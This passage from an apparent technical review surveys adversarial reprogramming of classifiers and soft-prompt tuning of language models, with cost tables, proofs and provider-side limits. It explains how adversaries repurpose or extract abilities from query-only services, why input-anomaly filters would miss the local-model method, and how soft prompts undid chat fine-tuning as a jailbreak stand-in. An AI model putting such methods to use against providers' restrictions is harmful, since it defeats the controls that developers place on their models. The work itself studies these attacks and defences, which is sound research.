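where p_S(k) and p_L(k) are the probabilities that the service and the local model give to label k. Next, they learn an input pattern for the local model, using exact gradients and the right answers. From then on, the local model classifies every new image and the adversary never contacts the service again.

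The researchers compared the methods on satellite photographs of ten kinds of land use, with 160 training images. Besides Clarifai, they tested two language models that accept images, LLaVA and GPT-4o. LLaVA's weights are public, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. The fees and calls in the table include those for classifying the 8,100 test images.

| Method | LLaVA: accuracy (%) | LLaVA: calls | GPT-4o: accuracy (%) | GPT-4o: fee | Clarifai: accuracy (%) | Clarifai: fee |
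|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.1 | 8,100 | 59.4 | $14.60 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Single pattern (2020 method) | 34.1 | about 1 million | 59.1 | $72.20 | 68.1 | $48.10 |
| Image-specific patterns (2023 method) | 39.4 | about 10 million | 60.1 | $101.00 | 72.1 | $67.30 |
| Local model | 73.1 | 160 | 87.2 | $0.30 | 83.2 | $0.20 |
| White-box pattern | 91.3 | not applicable | not available | not available | not available | not available |

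Repeated querying barely raised accuracy on GPT-4o and lowered it on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that modern models can be robust enough to ignore the small changes the search depends on. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the visual noise in a picture of a flower but named the same flower as before.

The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence than it looks. At the prices implied by the table, the two searches made only about 32,000 and 48,000 training calls. The researchers also asked the language models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 for each category, which is not a real probability. A model may well state the same round number before and after a small change to the image, which gives the search no information about whether the change helped.

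LLaVA offers a better test because the searches were far longer and the researchers could also use its gradients. In the white-box experiment, a learned pattern raised its accuracy to 91.3%, so an effective program existed, but millions of queries failed to find one. The query interface protected the model by making the program hard to find, though an adversary could get around it by learning the pattern on a public copy.

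Zheng and colleagues tested a version of that shortcut on image classifiers. They first used gradients to learn a program on a different classifier, then refined it by querying the target. With 10 random directions per estimate, these programs outperformed programs trained from scratch with 55 or 65 directions, in all four combinations of target and task. Each estimate took 11 queries per image instead of 56 or 66.

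### Which model performs the new task

The high scores in the local-model row come from the adversary's own frozen model, which performed the task with a learned pattern. Before that, GPT-4o and Clarifai's classifier each received 160 ordinary photographs and returned their usual kind of answer, so the scores do not show that anyone repurposed either service. The method is closer to distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, than to reprogramming a remote service.

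The service's contribution varies. With CLIP as the service, the full method reached 85.7% on the satellite photographs. Without CLIP, the local encoder reached 70.6% with a learned pattern and 80.1% when the researchers also trained an output layer. Querying CLIP thus added about six points to the best local result. If the Clarifai experiment used the same encoder, Clarifai's answers added only three points.

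On photographs of food, by contrast, accuracy rose from 18.0% with a purely local pattern to 68.8% with CLIP's answers, although that comparison omits the stronger control with a trained output layer. CLIP itself scored 85.9% from captions, so much of its ability did not carry over. A developer who withholds a task because it needs a large model therefore has less reason to worry about this method than its accuracy on satellite images suggests. But a filter that looks for strange patterns in the inputs would not stop the method, because the adversary's queries contain no such patterns.

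Some designs split the work between the service and a local model. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small local model to guide the choice of input pattern, then blends that model's output with the service's to make the final prediction. On Clarifai this gained 5.2 points for $0.40, while zeroth-order search needed over $100 for a similar gain. The service contributes to every answer but keeps its original task, as the method helps it recognise its usual categories in blurred or otherwise degraded images.

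### What makes a search expensive

A service can make a search harder by returning less. When Zhang and colleagues limited CLIP's output on the satellite photographs to the five highest scores, their method still reached 85.0% accuracy. With only the top label and its score, accuracy fell to 80.1%. With the top label alone, it was 70.7%, nearly the same as with a pattern learned locally without the service.

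Bare labels hinder zeroth-order search more directly, because it works by comparing scores. An adversary can create a substitute score by sending many randomly altered copies of an input and counting how often each label appears. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which concerns ordinary adversarial examples, used 50 samples for each such score. At that rate, the 22,000 queries of the earlier example become 1.1 million. Reprogramming is still possible with bare labels, as Neekhara and colleagues had already shown by training text programs on rewards, but each query provides less information.

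Noise in the scores has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues note that reducing β makes the slope more accurate only until random variation swamps the difference between the two losses. A larger β makes that difference easier to detect but the slope less accurate. When Oh and colleagues added noise to a standard test function with 100 variables, the one-sided estimate from 2020 deteriorated quickly, while their two-sided version held up better.

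Prices and rate limits matter mainly for long searches. At $1.20 per thousand queries, the example search costs $26. But on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the two older methods each made roughly 100 million calls to CLIP, which would cost about $120,000 per method at that price, and both were slightly less accurate than plain captions. With a limit of ten queries a second, the example search's 22,000 queries take 37 minutes, and 100 million take 116 days. Neither prices nor rate limits would hinder an adversary who needs only 160 answers to train their own model.

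## Learned prompts for language models

Neekhara and colleagues had to train a table of word substitutions because an optimiser cannot change a word slightly. An adversary with access to a language model's internals can avoid this problem. The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector whose numbers an optimiser can change gradually. The adversary learns from examples a sequence of such vectors, called a soft prompt, and feeds it to the frozen model along with the embeddings of the ordinary text.

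### How to train a soft prompt

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the simplest form of the method:

1. Create k vectors of the same width as the model's embeddings, with random starting values or the embeddings of real words.
2. Put them in front of the embeddings of a training example.
3. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence and compute the loss.
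4. Use the gradient of the loss to change the k vectors, and nothing else.
5. Repeat with more examples.

If P is the soft prompt, X the embedded example and y the right answer, the loss is

−log p(y | [P; X])

where [P; X] means one sequence followed by the other. The answer y is itself text, such as "true" or "false", so the output mapping is trivial. There is no need to let "white shark" stand for "three".

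A soft prompt of k vectors has k × e adjustable numbers, where e is the width of an embedding. The largest model that Lester and colleagues used, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of five vectors therefore has 20,480 numbers, about one for every 540,000 weights. The standard prompt in their experiments had 100 vectors, or 409,600 numbers.

Like an adversarial program, the soft prompt is the same for every input. But it has its own positions in the sequence, whereas the 2018 program was added to the image. The soft prompt affects the rest of the sequence through attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different positions.

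### Hard prompts and prefix-tuning

A hard prompt can only use the embeddings of real tokens. Every hard prompt is therefore also a possible soft prompt of the same length, so the best soft prompt of a given length is at least as good as the best hard prompt of that length. However, only hard prompts work through a text interface.

In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) inserted learned vectors at every layer of a language model to make it turn a table of data about a restaurant, such as its name, food and prices, into a sentence. A person could follow a written instruction to summarise the table, but GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not.

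With learned vectors at every layer, the same model scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written sentences, compared with 68.2 for fine-tuning. The vectors contained about 250,000 numbers, less than 0.1% as many as the model's 345 million weights. When Li and Liang restricted the vectors to the input, as in a soft prompt, the score was 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty. Using vectors at every layer improved the score but required full access to the model.

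Prefix-tuning has done less well on newer models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that it consistently scored lower than LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. They attribute this to the prefix and the input competing for attention, so that when either is long, the other gets less.

### Larger models are easier to prompt

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for five sizes of the T5 model and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. On small models, soft prompts scored well below fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. The largest model also gave strong results with shorter prompts, even with a single vector.

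The learned prompts also did far better than written ones. T5-Large with a learned prompt scored higher than GPT-3 with a written prompt and a few solved examples, although GPT-3 was over 220 times larger. However, the learned prompt was trained on the whole training set, while the written prompt had room for only a few examples.

Lester and colleagues got these results from T5 models whose weights they had first changed. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps in text, and each of its outputs began with a special marker. The researchers trained it further to continue ordinary text, for a tenth as many steps as the original training, and then froze it.

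Without this preparation, soft prompts worked well on only the smallest and largest of the five T5 models. On many tasks, the three middle-sized models never learned to output a permitted answer and scored zero. They copied parts of the question or output nothing. Repeated runs gave similar results, so chance does not explain the failures. Fine-tuning easily overcomes the tendency to start with a marker, but a soft prompt has to counteract it without changing the weights. This resembles the cat and dog experiment, in which no learned pattern could make an image classifier swap the labels it already used.

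Soft prompts can also be difficult to train. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) lists sensitivity to the learning rate and to the starting values among the method's main problems. Belanec, Pecher and colleagues note in *PEFT-Bench* (2025) that people who want an alternative to full fine-tuning that uses fewer resources mostly choose LoRA and rarely use other methods, such as soft prompts.

### Measuring how far away a task is

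If larger models need fewer vectors, the number of vectors needed could measure how accessible a task is. Nordby (2025) developed this idea in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* to help find hidden abilities. An optimiser can search much more thoroughly than an evaluator who writes prompts by hand.

For a model M, a set of task examples D and a loss threshold T, Nordby defines the conditional distance as

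C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T }

where L(M, D, n) is the loss with a trained soft prompt of n vectors, or soft tokens. The distance is the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to the threshold. If there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for conditional saturation, the length beyond which another token brings no meaningful improvement.

Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of small language models. The table shows the loss of the version with 160 million weights at different prompt lengths.

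| Task | No prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a one-token string | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token string | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Find a path on a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Predict moves in chess games | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Predict the token eight places further on | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
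| Predict ordinary text from the training data | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With a loss threshold of 1, the distance to repeating one token is one soft token, and the distance to the nine-token string is between 5 and 16. Chess needs more than 64 soft tokens, and with 256 the loss is 0.94. The last row, ordinary text, is a control. The model had already trained on such text, so a prompt that greatly improved its predictions there would have suggested that it was performing below its ability. Nordby found no sign of this.

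The results also agree with Lester and colleagues' finding that soft prompts work better on larger models. With one soft token, the loss on the easiest repetition task was 1.81 for a model with 70 million weights and 0.16 for one with 410 million.

### A lower loss without a working ability

On chess, the loss of the 160-million-weight model fell as the prompt grew, from 2.40 with no prompt to 0.91 with 1,024 soft tokens. This means that the probability the model typically gave the right next token rose from 9% to 40%. Despite the lower loss, the model still struggled to produce legal moves, even with the longest prompt. In one sample it continued a game between two strong players in almost the right notation, but the moves were invalid. Many other samples drifted into text unrelated to chess.

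Nordby concludes that the model probably has no significant hidden chess ability. The prompt seems to exploit many small mechanisms in the model that improve surface features such as the format of the moves. The long prompt may also have supplied some of the improvement, since Nordby trained it on 28 million tokens of game records. Each soft token was generated by its own small network from the two players' ratings. At 1,024 tokens, these networks have about 100 million weights in total, compared with 160 million in the model.

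The problem is even clearer when Pythia predicts later tokens. With 64 soft tokens, its loss fell from 22.1 to 8.51, only a little better than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. Nordby saw no pattern in the sample outputs and suspected that the prompt just favoured common tokens.

A threshold on the loss can therefore be misleading. Pathfinding reaches a loss below 1 with four soft tokens, but that does not mean the model finds the paths. Even the 410-million-weight model with 64 soft tokens solved one board perfectly but labeled another unsolvable when a path existed. For a capability restriction, the useful threshold would be a success rate, such as the share of legal moves or solved boards, and the definition works equally well with such a threshold.

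### Undoing chat training

Nordby also tested whether a soft prompt can reverse fine-tuning, as a stand-in for a jailbreak. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has a base version that continues text and a chat version that its developers trained further to answer users. Nordby trained prompts to make each version predict ordinary web pages.

| Version | No prompt | 1 token | 4 tokens | 16 tokens | 64 tokens |
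|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.310 | 2.342 | 2.292 | 2.286 | 2.285 |
| Chat | 2.334 | 2.354 | 2.307 | 2.296 | 2.294 |

With 64 soft tokens, the chat version predicted web pages better than the base version did without a prompt. But a soft prompt improved the base version too, because these web pages differ somewhat from its training data, so the fair comparison is between the two prompted versions. Prompting both versions reduced the gap between them from 0.024 to 0.009, or by nearly two thirds.

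The remaining difference was visible in the outputs, where the prompted chat version was still far more likely than the base version to produce dialogues. It was also more likely than the ordinary chat version to give questionable replies as the assistant. Nordby sees this as further support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow and that inputs alone can undo it. The evidence is modest, because the two versions were very similar at predicting web pages to begin with, and the experiment did not measure how often the model refused requests.

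### What a failed search means

Nordby argues that a soft prompt can always access a model's workings, because the gradients that trained the model also reach the prompt. The search for a working prompt can still fail. Prompt training was unstable, especially on the repetition tasks. With 64 soft tokens, the smallest model had a loss of 0.32 on a five-token string but only 0.005 on a nine-token string, which should be harder. On pathfinding, 16 soft tokens gave better results than 64 in the two larger models.

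Nordby tested models that were tiny by current standards and ran everything on one consumer graphics card. Most searches had to stop before the loss had levelled off, so the measured distances are upper limits, and a better search might find shorter prompts. A small distance shows that someone who controls the embeddings can easily get the model to perform the task, but a large distance, like any failed search, does not prove that a restriction will hold.

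### New tasks on larger models

When a soft prompt succeeds on a larger model, the answers may come from the prompt. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained 16 vectors that made a frozen Llama model with about a billion weights reproduce a text of 7,168 tokens, or 448 tokens per vector. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, got frozen models to output hundreds of correct tokens at once from two learned vectors. This was new for language models, which ordinarily produce one token at a time, but the researchers had to learn new vectors for each text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that no prompt, however long, can add more than a fixed amount of new information.

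Tests on new problems give better evidence about the model. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on seven operations on digit strings, such as sorting and reversing. They then froze it and trained 20 soft tokens for each of two new operations. One moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. The other replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1.

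The prompted model was almost perfect at combining a new operation with an old one that had appeared alongside it in the soft tokens' training. When the researchers left one of the old operations out of that training, accuracy on combinations with it averaged 72% for the first new operation and 85% for the second, so the soft tokens had conveyed something general about the new operations, though imperfectly. Both new operations were close to what the model already knew, and the second just reverses the output of one of the original seven. Berthon and colleagues note that, according to earlier theoretical work, prompt tuning can only succeed on tasks not too different from those in the model's training.

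The largest gains come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, published in November 2026. They collected pairs of models with 7 to 35 billion weights. In each pair, one model was an expert that its developers had improved at mathematics, programming or multi-step computer tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The other was the same model before that training. Zhang and colleagues froze the earlier model and trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors on the expert's correct solutions. They then measured how much of the expert's advantage the prompt recovered:

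R = (prompted score − original score) / (expert's score − original score)

R was at least 90% in 22 of 23 tests. In one of them, a model with 32 billion weights had to fix bugs in real software. It solved 24.9% of the problems without a soft prompt and 45.7% with one, while the expert solved 44.1%. This score counts working solutions, so the objection to Nordby's chess results does not apply. Putting four soft prompts in a row, one each for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, raised a smaller model's average score over the four areas from 50.4% to 67.8%.

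Written instructions were much less effective than the soft prompt. For one mathematics model, the soft prompt removed 86.8% of the difference between the original model's predictions and the expert's, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify its work removed at most 2.1%. The researchers did not run an automated search for better wording, so a more effective hard prompt may exist. It would be hard to find one by reading the soft prompt, because the nearest word to each vector was usually the one it had started from. This was true of 84% to 100% of the vectors in six models, although in five of those models most vectors had moved far from their starting word.

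Some of the percentages overstate the method's success. When the expert's advantage over the original model is small, chance differences have a large effect on R, which reached 200% in a test where the expert was less than three points better. The researchers also chose some prompts by their scores on the test problems. The original models could already do part of each task, and nobody had tried to withhold these tasks. An adversary using the method on a withheld task would first need many correct solutions, either from a model that already performs the task or from another source.

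## Theory of when a classifier can be reprogrammed

Elsayed and colleagues showed that an adversarial program can only add a constant to the output of a linear model. If the model sorts points in a plane into two classes, its boundary is a straight line, which the program can shift but not rotate. The model can then perform a new task only if a line parallel to the original boundary separates the new classes.

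Very little non-linearity is needed to change this. A ReLU, a standard unit in neural networks, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. Take

f(x) = relu(x + p₁) + relu(−x + p₂)

for x between −1 and 1, with the program p = (p₁, p₂). If p = (0, −10), the second unit never receives more than −9 and stays at zero. What remains is relu(x), which rises with x once x is positive. If p = (−10, 0), the first unit stays at zero and the output is relu(−x), which falls as x rises towards zero. The program thus reverses how the output depends on the data. Without the two ReLUs, x would cancel out and the output would be p₁ + p₂, whatever the data.

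The program here sets each unit's shift separately. In a real network, the program is part of the input and affects each unit only through that unit's weights, so the adversary may not be able to choose every shift freely.

### Gradient alignment

Nearly all neural networks are non-linear, but some are still hard to reprogram. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) looked for an explanation in the gradients. The same program has to work for every example, so it matters whether the gradients from different examples would change it in similar ways.

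Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the program's pixels, and let g be the average over all n examples. A small change δ to the program changes the average loss by about δ·g. If each pixel may change by at most 1, the best change moves every pixel by 1 against the sign of its gradient. The loss then falls by about

‖g‖₁ = Σ_j |g_j|

This sum is large when the program has many pixels and when the examples' gradients do not cancel. Zheng and colleagues measure the lack of cancellation by

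r = ‖g‖₁ / ((1/n) Σ_i ‖g_i‖₁)

which lies between 0 and 1. If two examples have the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0) and r is 2/3. If they have the gradients (2, 1) and (−2, −1), r is 0, and any small change that helps one example hurts the other.

The same measure explains why linear models fail. With the usual loss, a linear classifier's average gradient depends only on the gap between its average predicted probability for each label and that label's true frequency. Once the program has closed these gaps, the gradients cancel and the search stops, even if many examples are still wrong.

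Zheng and colleagues tested 14 combinations of network, original training and new task. The table gives the range across the networks in each group, in per cent.

| Original training | New task | Accuracy | r before the search | r after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Chinese digits | 97.2–98.1 | 18.4–19.3 | 19.4–21.1 |
| ImageNet | MNIST digits | 90.1–90.6 | 17.5–29.0 | 18.8–20.3 |
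| ImageNet (AlexNet only) | CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| MNIST digits | Chinese digits | 45.3–49.1 | 14.5–16.4 | 9.1–13.6 |
| Chinese digits | MNIST digits | 19.1–21.8 | 92.1–92.8 | 4.8–5.3 |
| None (random weights) | Either kind of digit | 9.0–28.7 | 4.0–6.9 | 3.4–6.4 |

Networks trained to classify handwritten Chinese digits could hardly be reprogrammed to classify Arabic ones, while networks trained on ordinary photographs could be reprogrammed to classify both. Similarity between the tasks evidently did not help. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reprogramming works best when the network has learned a complex function and the new task is simple. A network trained only to distinguish ten digits has learned a simple function, even if its architecture is large.

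Alignment after the search correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.98), but alignment before the search did not correlate significantly with it. The networks trained on Chinese digits had by far the highest alignment at the start and some of the lowest at the end. At first they gave nearly all the new digits the same few labels, so the gradients probably all pointed away from those labels without helping to tell the digits apart.

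Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, object that the correlation after the search is unsurprising and that it is unclear how to use it to predict success. The objection is strong, because a provider has to run the search to learn the final alignment, and by then already knows the accuracy.

Program size also had the predicted effect, but it was weaker. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the program from 224 to 64 pixels on each side, AlexNet's accuracy on MNIST fell from 90.1% to 76.5%, and EfficientNet's fell from 90.6% to 70.6%.

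### A proof for random networks

Englert and Lazić proved that some networks can be reprogrammed without any training at all. Their network has d inputs and one layer of k ReLU neurons:

N(x) = Σ_j a_j relu(w_j·x)

The weights w_j and a_j are random, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. The new task is a simplified version of recognising black-and-white images. One class has a prototype φ, a pattern of d black and white pixels, and the other class's prototype is the negative of φ. Each example is a copy of its class's prototype in which each pixel has been flipped with probability ½ − τ. With τ = 0.05, an average of 55% of the pixels match the prototype.

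A neuron is helpful if it pushes the output towards the right class when it responds to a prototype, and unhelpful if it pushes the other way. In a random network each neuron has an even chance of being helpful, so the two groups roughly cancel. The adversary therefore looks for a program p with

- w_j·p = 0 for every helpful neuron, which leaves it alone;
- w_j·p = −√(d/u) for every unhelpful neuron, where u is the number of unhelpful neurons.

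These are k equations in d unknowns. If the network is no wider than its input (k ≤ d), they have a solution with probability 1. The large negative shift then silences the unhelpful neurons, as −10 silenced one of the two neurons in the small example.

With 10,000 pixels with values of ±1 and 100 neurons, half of them unhelpful, the shift is −√200, or about −14. The data alone gives each neuron an input with a standard deviation of 1, so a neuron shifted this far almost never responds.

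The expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows, provided that the data is too weak to reactivate the silenced neurons and the difference between the classes is large enough for the number of neurons. For instance, if k grows in proportion to √d, 1/τ must grow more slowly than the fourth root of d.

The theorem's proof constructs a suitable program from the weights and the prototype. However, an adversary who knows the prototype does not need the network, because comparing each image with the prototype pixel by pixel solves the task. The proof therefore shows how inputs can redirect a network's computation, but not that the network contributes anything the adversary lacks.

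### Training that makes reprogramming fail

Training can remove the variety of neurons on which this construction depends. Englert and Lazić study training data in which any two examples of the same class have a positive dot product and any two examples of different classes have a dot product of zero or less. They assume unlimited training with infinitely small steps, and mild conditions on the starting weights. Every neuron then ends up pointing in one of two directions or shrinks to nothing in relative terms. Up to an overall scale, the network becomes

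N(x) = relu(v₊·x) − relu(v₋·x)

where v₊ is the shortest vector whose dot product with every positive training example is at least 1, and v₋ is the same for the negative examples.

If N(x + p) is positive, v₊·(x + p) is larger than v₋·(x + p), and if N(x + p) is negative, v₊·(x + p) is smaller. Any nonzero output therefore has the same sign as (v₊ − v₋)·(x + p). The network classifies like a linear model despite its ReLUs, so the program can again only shift the decision boundary.

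Suppose the new task runs against this direction, so that the class that should get a positive output lies on the negative side. Englert and Lazić prove that no program can then achieve an accuracy above

½ + ½ exp(−2dτ²c²)

where c is the cosine of the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋. With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.05, the limit is 56.8% if c is 0.2. But if the prototype is unrelated to the training data, c is typically only about 1/√d, or 0.01, and the limit is 99.8%, which rules out almost nothing.

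The theorem also assumes that the adversary fixes the output mapping before knowing which way round the task's two labels go. It does not cover an adversary who can swap the labels afterwards. This fits the cat and dog experiment, where the search failed with one pairing of labels and succeeded with the opposite one. Englert and Lazić did not test whether long training protects real networks and leave this to future work.

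### Why untrained networks failed in 2018

The proof for random networks seems to conflict with the 2018 control experiments, in which most untrained networks could not be reprogrammed to read digits. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that badly scaled weights caused the failures. The networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a recorded mean from their inputs and divide by the recorded spread. In an untrained network, these values are 0 and 1 by default, so the layers do nothing and signals can shrink or grow from layer to layer.

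Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each untrained network so that the normalisation layers could record means and variances. They then froze each network, with its weights still random, and searched for a program that would make it classify MNIST digits. The table compares their results, in per cent, with earlier ones from Zheng and colleagues for EfficientNet and from Elsayed and colleagues for the other networks.

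| Network | Trained on ImageNet | Untrained, earlier result | Untrained, normalisation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5 | 45.4 | 90.2 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6 | 17.6 | 90.9 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3 | 10.3 | 72.0 |
| EfficientNet | 90.6 | 11.8 | 91.8 |

The last two columns differ in more than normalisation. Englert and Lazić got these scores by enlarging the digit to fill the input and blending it with the program, in a mixture that was 4.6% digit. This usually worked better than surrounding the digit with a frame, and the digit's share of the mixture mattered a great deal. Even so, scores of around 90% from random weights show that the networks did not need training on images and that most of the failures of 2018 came from the set-up.

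This conclusion holds for easy tasks. With pictures of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters, the accuracy of the untrained networks was lower in several cases. For harder tasks, theory also supports the common observation that better models are easier to reprogram. Chung, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reprogramming Demystified*, treat the reprogrammed model as an extremely wide network, whose training depends on a matrix recording how similarly it responds to each pair of examples. They bound its average squared error on the N training examples by

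(1/N) · σ/(σ + λ) · ‖Y‖²

where λ is the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, σ is a constant that stabilises the fit, and Y contains the right answers. When λ is large, the model responds differently enough to different examples to fit all of them. With further assumptions, such as a linear output mapping, Chung and colleagues relate λ to the corresponding eigenvalue for the original model. They also describe an earlier bound that adds the original model's error to a measure of the distance between the old and new data.

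Both bounds give conditions under which reprogramming works. When λ is small or the data are far apart, they guarantee little, but reprogramming may still succeed.

### Reachable labels and relabelling

In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye and colleagues start from what the adversary controls instead of from the model's internals. When a classifier returns only a label, the adversary controls only which labels the inputs produce and how the output mapping renames them.

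Let R(f̂) be the error rate of the reprogrammed classifier that the adversary ends up with. Let R_best be the lowest error rate possible with any allowed combination of input transformation and output mapping, and R* the lowest possible with any classifier at all. Then

R(f̂) − R* = [R(f̂) − R_best] + [R_best − R*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the adversary has only a limited number of examples. The second is the approximation error, which remains no matter how many examples the adversary collects.

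**Estimation error.** The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most

η + 4√6 · √( [log Π_reach(2n) + log Π_relabel(2n) + log(1/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of labelled examples, and η is how far the search falls short of the best fit to them. Π_reach(2n) is the largest number of different label sequences that the adversary can produce on 2n inputs by varying the input transformation. Π_relabel(2n) is the largest number of ways the allowed output mappings can rename one such sequence. An adversary with more input transformations or output mappings to choose from may need more examples to choose well.

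For an additive program on an ordinary ReLU network, the logarithm of the first count grows at most in proportion to the number of adjustable pixel values times the number of layers, apart from a slowly growing factor. The second count depends only on the labels the classifier assigns to the new inputs. If an ImageNet classifier assigns them only 12 of its 1,000 labels, renaming the other 988 makes no difference.

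The bound holds for every task and every classifier, but this generality makes it very loose. The 2018 frames had about 264,000 adjustable values. If the logarithms added up to only 264,000, the bound would require about 2.5 billion examples to guarantee an estimation error below ten percentage points. In practice, frames of that size worked on new digits after training on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images.

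Ye and colleagues also construct a family of two-class tasks on which no learning method can do much better than the bound, but ordinary tasks may be less demanding.

Ye and colleagues split the approximation error exactly into two losses. For a given input transformation, information loss occurs when the classifier gives the same label to inputs with different right answers. Relabelling restriction is the extra error that occurs when the best output mapping is not among those allowed. The approximation error is the smallest sum of the two losses over all allowed input transformations.

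Suppose that an adversary wants to distinguish two equally common classes, and the program sends 90% of the first class and 20% of the second to label A. All other inputs reach label B. The best mapping translates A as "first class" and B as "second class", and is right for

½ × 90% + ½ × 80% = 85%

of the inputs. The reverse mapping is right for 15%, and giving the same answer every time is right for 50%. No relabelling can therefore exceed 85%. If a perfect classifier for the task exists, the information loss is 15 percentage points. An adversary restricted to the reverse mapping would lose another 70 points through the relabelling restriction.

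The limit of 85% applies to this program and these two labels. If labels B and C perfectly separated the classes among the inputs outside A, the limit would rise to 90%. A different program might raise it further.

### Testing the two limits

Ye and colleagues first checked the theory on an artificial task with 16 possible inputs, where they could calculate every error rate exactly. They gave the adversary the same 256 possible classifiers through either the input transformation or the output mapping. The estimation error was identical in both cases, averaging 17.65 percentage points with eight examples and disappearing by 512. They also produced the same approximation error in two ways, by merging labels and by restricting the mapping, and using the formula, they correctly identified the cause each time. Because they designed the task to match the theory, these results mainly confirm the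 mathematics.

Their second test used real classifiers that they had trained to read upright MNIST digits. The new task was to decide whether a digit rotated 90 degrees was odd or even. The adversary could leave the image alone or choose one of four rotations. The output mapping was either a single threshold, such as "5 and above means odd", or any of the 1,024 ways to sort ten labels into two groups. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a fully connected network and a small convolutional network.

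| Input | Output mapping | Fully connected, 50 examples | Fully connected, 3,200 examples | Convolutional, 50 examples | Convolutional, 3,200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Threshold | 53.0 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| Unchanged | Any | 55.8 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 64.6 |
| Four rotations | Threshold | 60.3 | 63.9 | 63.8 | 66.5 |
| Four rotations | Any | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

When the adversary could vary both the rotation and the mapping freely, 50 examples were enough to find the rotation that turns the digits upright. When either was restricted, 64 times as many examples added only a few points. Restricting the adversary's options was therefore far more effective than restricting their data. However, these networks could already read upright digits, and the adversary only had to turn the image and sort the answers into odd and even. The result is therefore weak evidence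 about tasks that a model has never learned.

Untrained networks scored only 56% and 49% with the same rotations and mappings. This is compatible with the results of Englert and Lazić, because a large learned pattern can produce useful responses from random weights even though four rotations cannot. Englert and Lazić optimised patterns with at least 150,528 adjustable values, while Ye and colleagues chose among 4,096 combinations of rotation and mapping.

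### Guarantees for a defender

The relabelling argument implies a limit on an adversary's accuracy that holds for every model and every program. If a service has K possible outputs and the new task has C equally common answers, each output can stand for only one answer, so accuracy from a single query cannot exceed K/C. For example, a service that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" can correctly classify at most 20% of digit images when all ten digits are equally common. But an adversary may send the same image several times with different programs, and four queries can produce 16 different combinations of outputs, enough to encode ten digits. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, the limit gives no protection against a ten-answer task even in a single query.

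A provider can also use the theory to work out why an attack failed. The provider can count how often inputs from each class receive each label to tell whether the program mixed the classes or the attacker chose a poor mapping between labels and classes. If the mapping was the problem, the model is more vulnerable than the attack's accuracy suggests.

Certifying a model as safe would require proof that every available program mixes the classes, and no published result provides this for a realistic network. Ye and colleagues give an upper limit on the approximation error that a provider can estimate from data. A small value guarantees that a good program exists, but a large value doesn't rule one out. Their bound on the estimation error doesn't automatically apply to services that return scores, and their explicit rates don't cover transformers. Low gradient alignment after a search may only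 mean that the search was poor. Englert and Lazić's impossibility theorem covers all additive programs, but only for idealised two-layer networks and for tasks that run in the wrong direction.

Providers can watch for attacks, for example by flagging accounts that send many nearly identical queries, as Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2022, but this protects the service and is not proof of anything about the model. In the rotation experiment, Ye and colleagues could find the best combination by trying all 4,096, but nobody can try every possible pattern when the pattern has 150,528 adjustable values.

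## Theory of what a prompt can make a fixed transformer do

Almost all language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between attention and a small network called an MLP. Attention combines information from different tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately. A prompt can therefore influence how a transformer processes the rest of the input only through attention.

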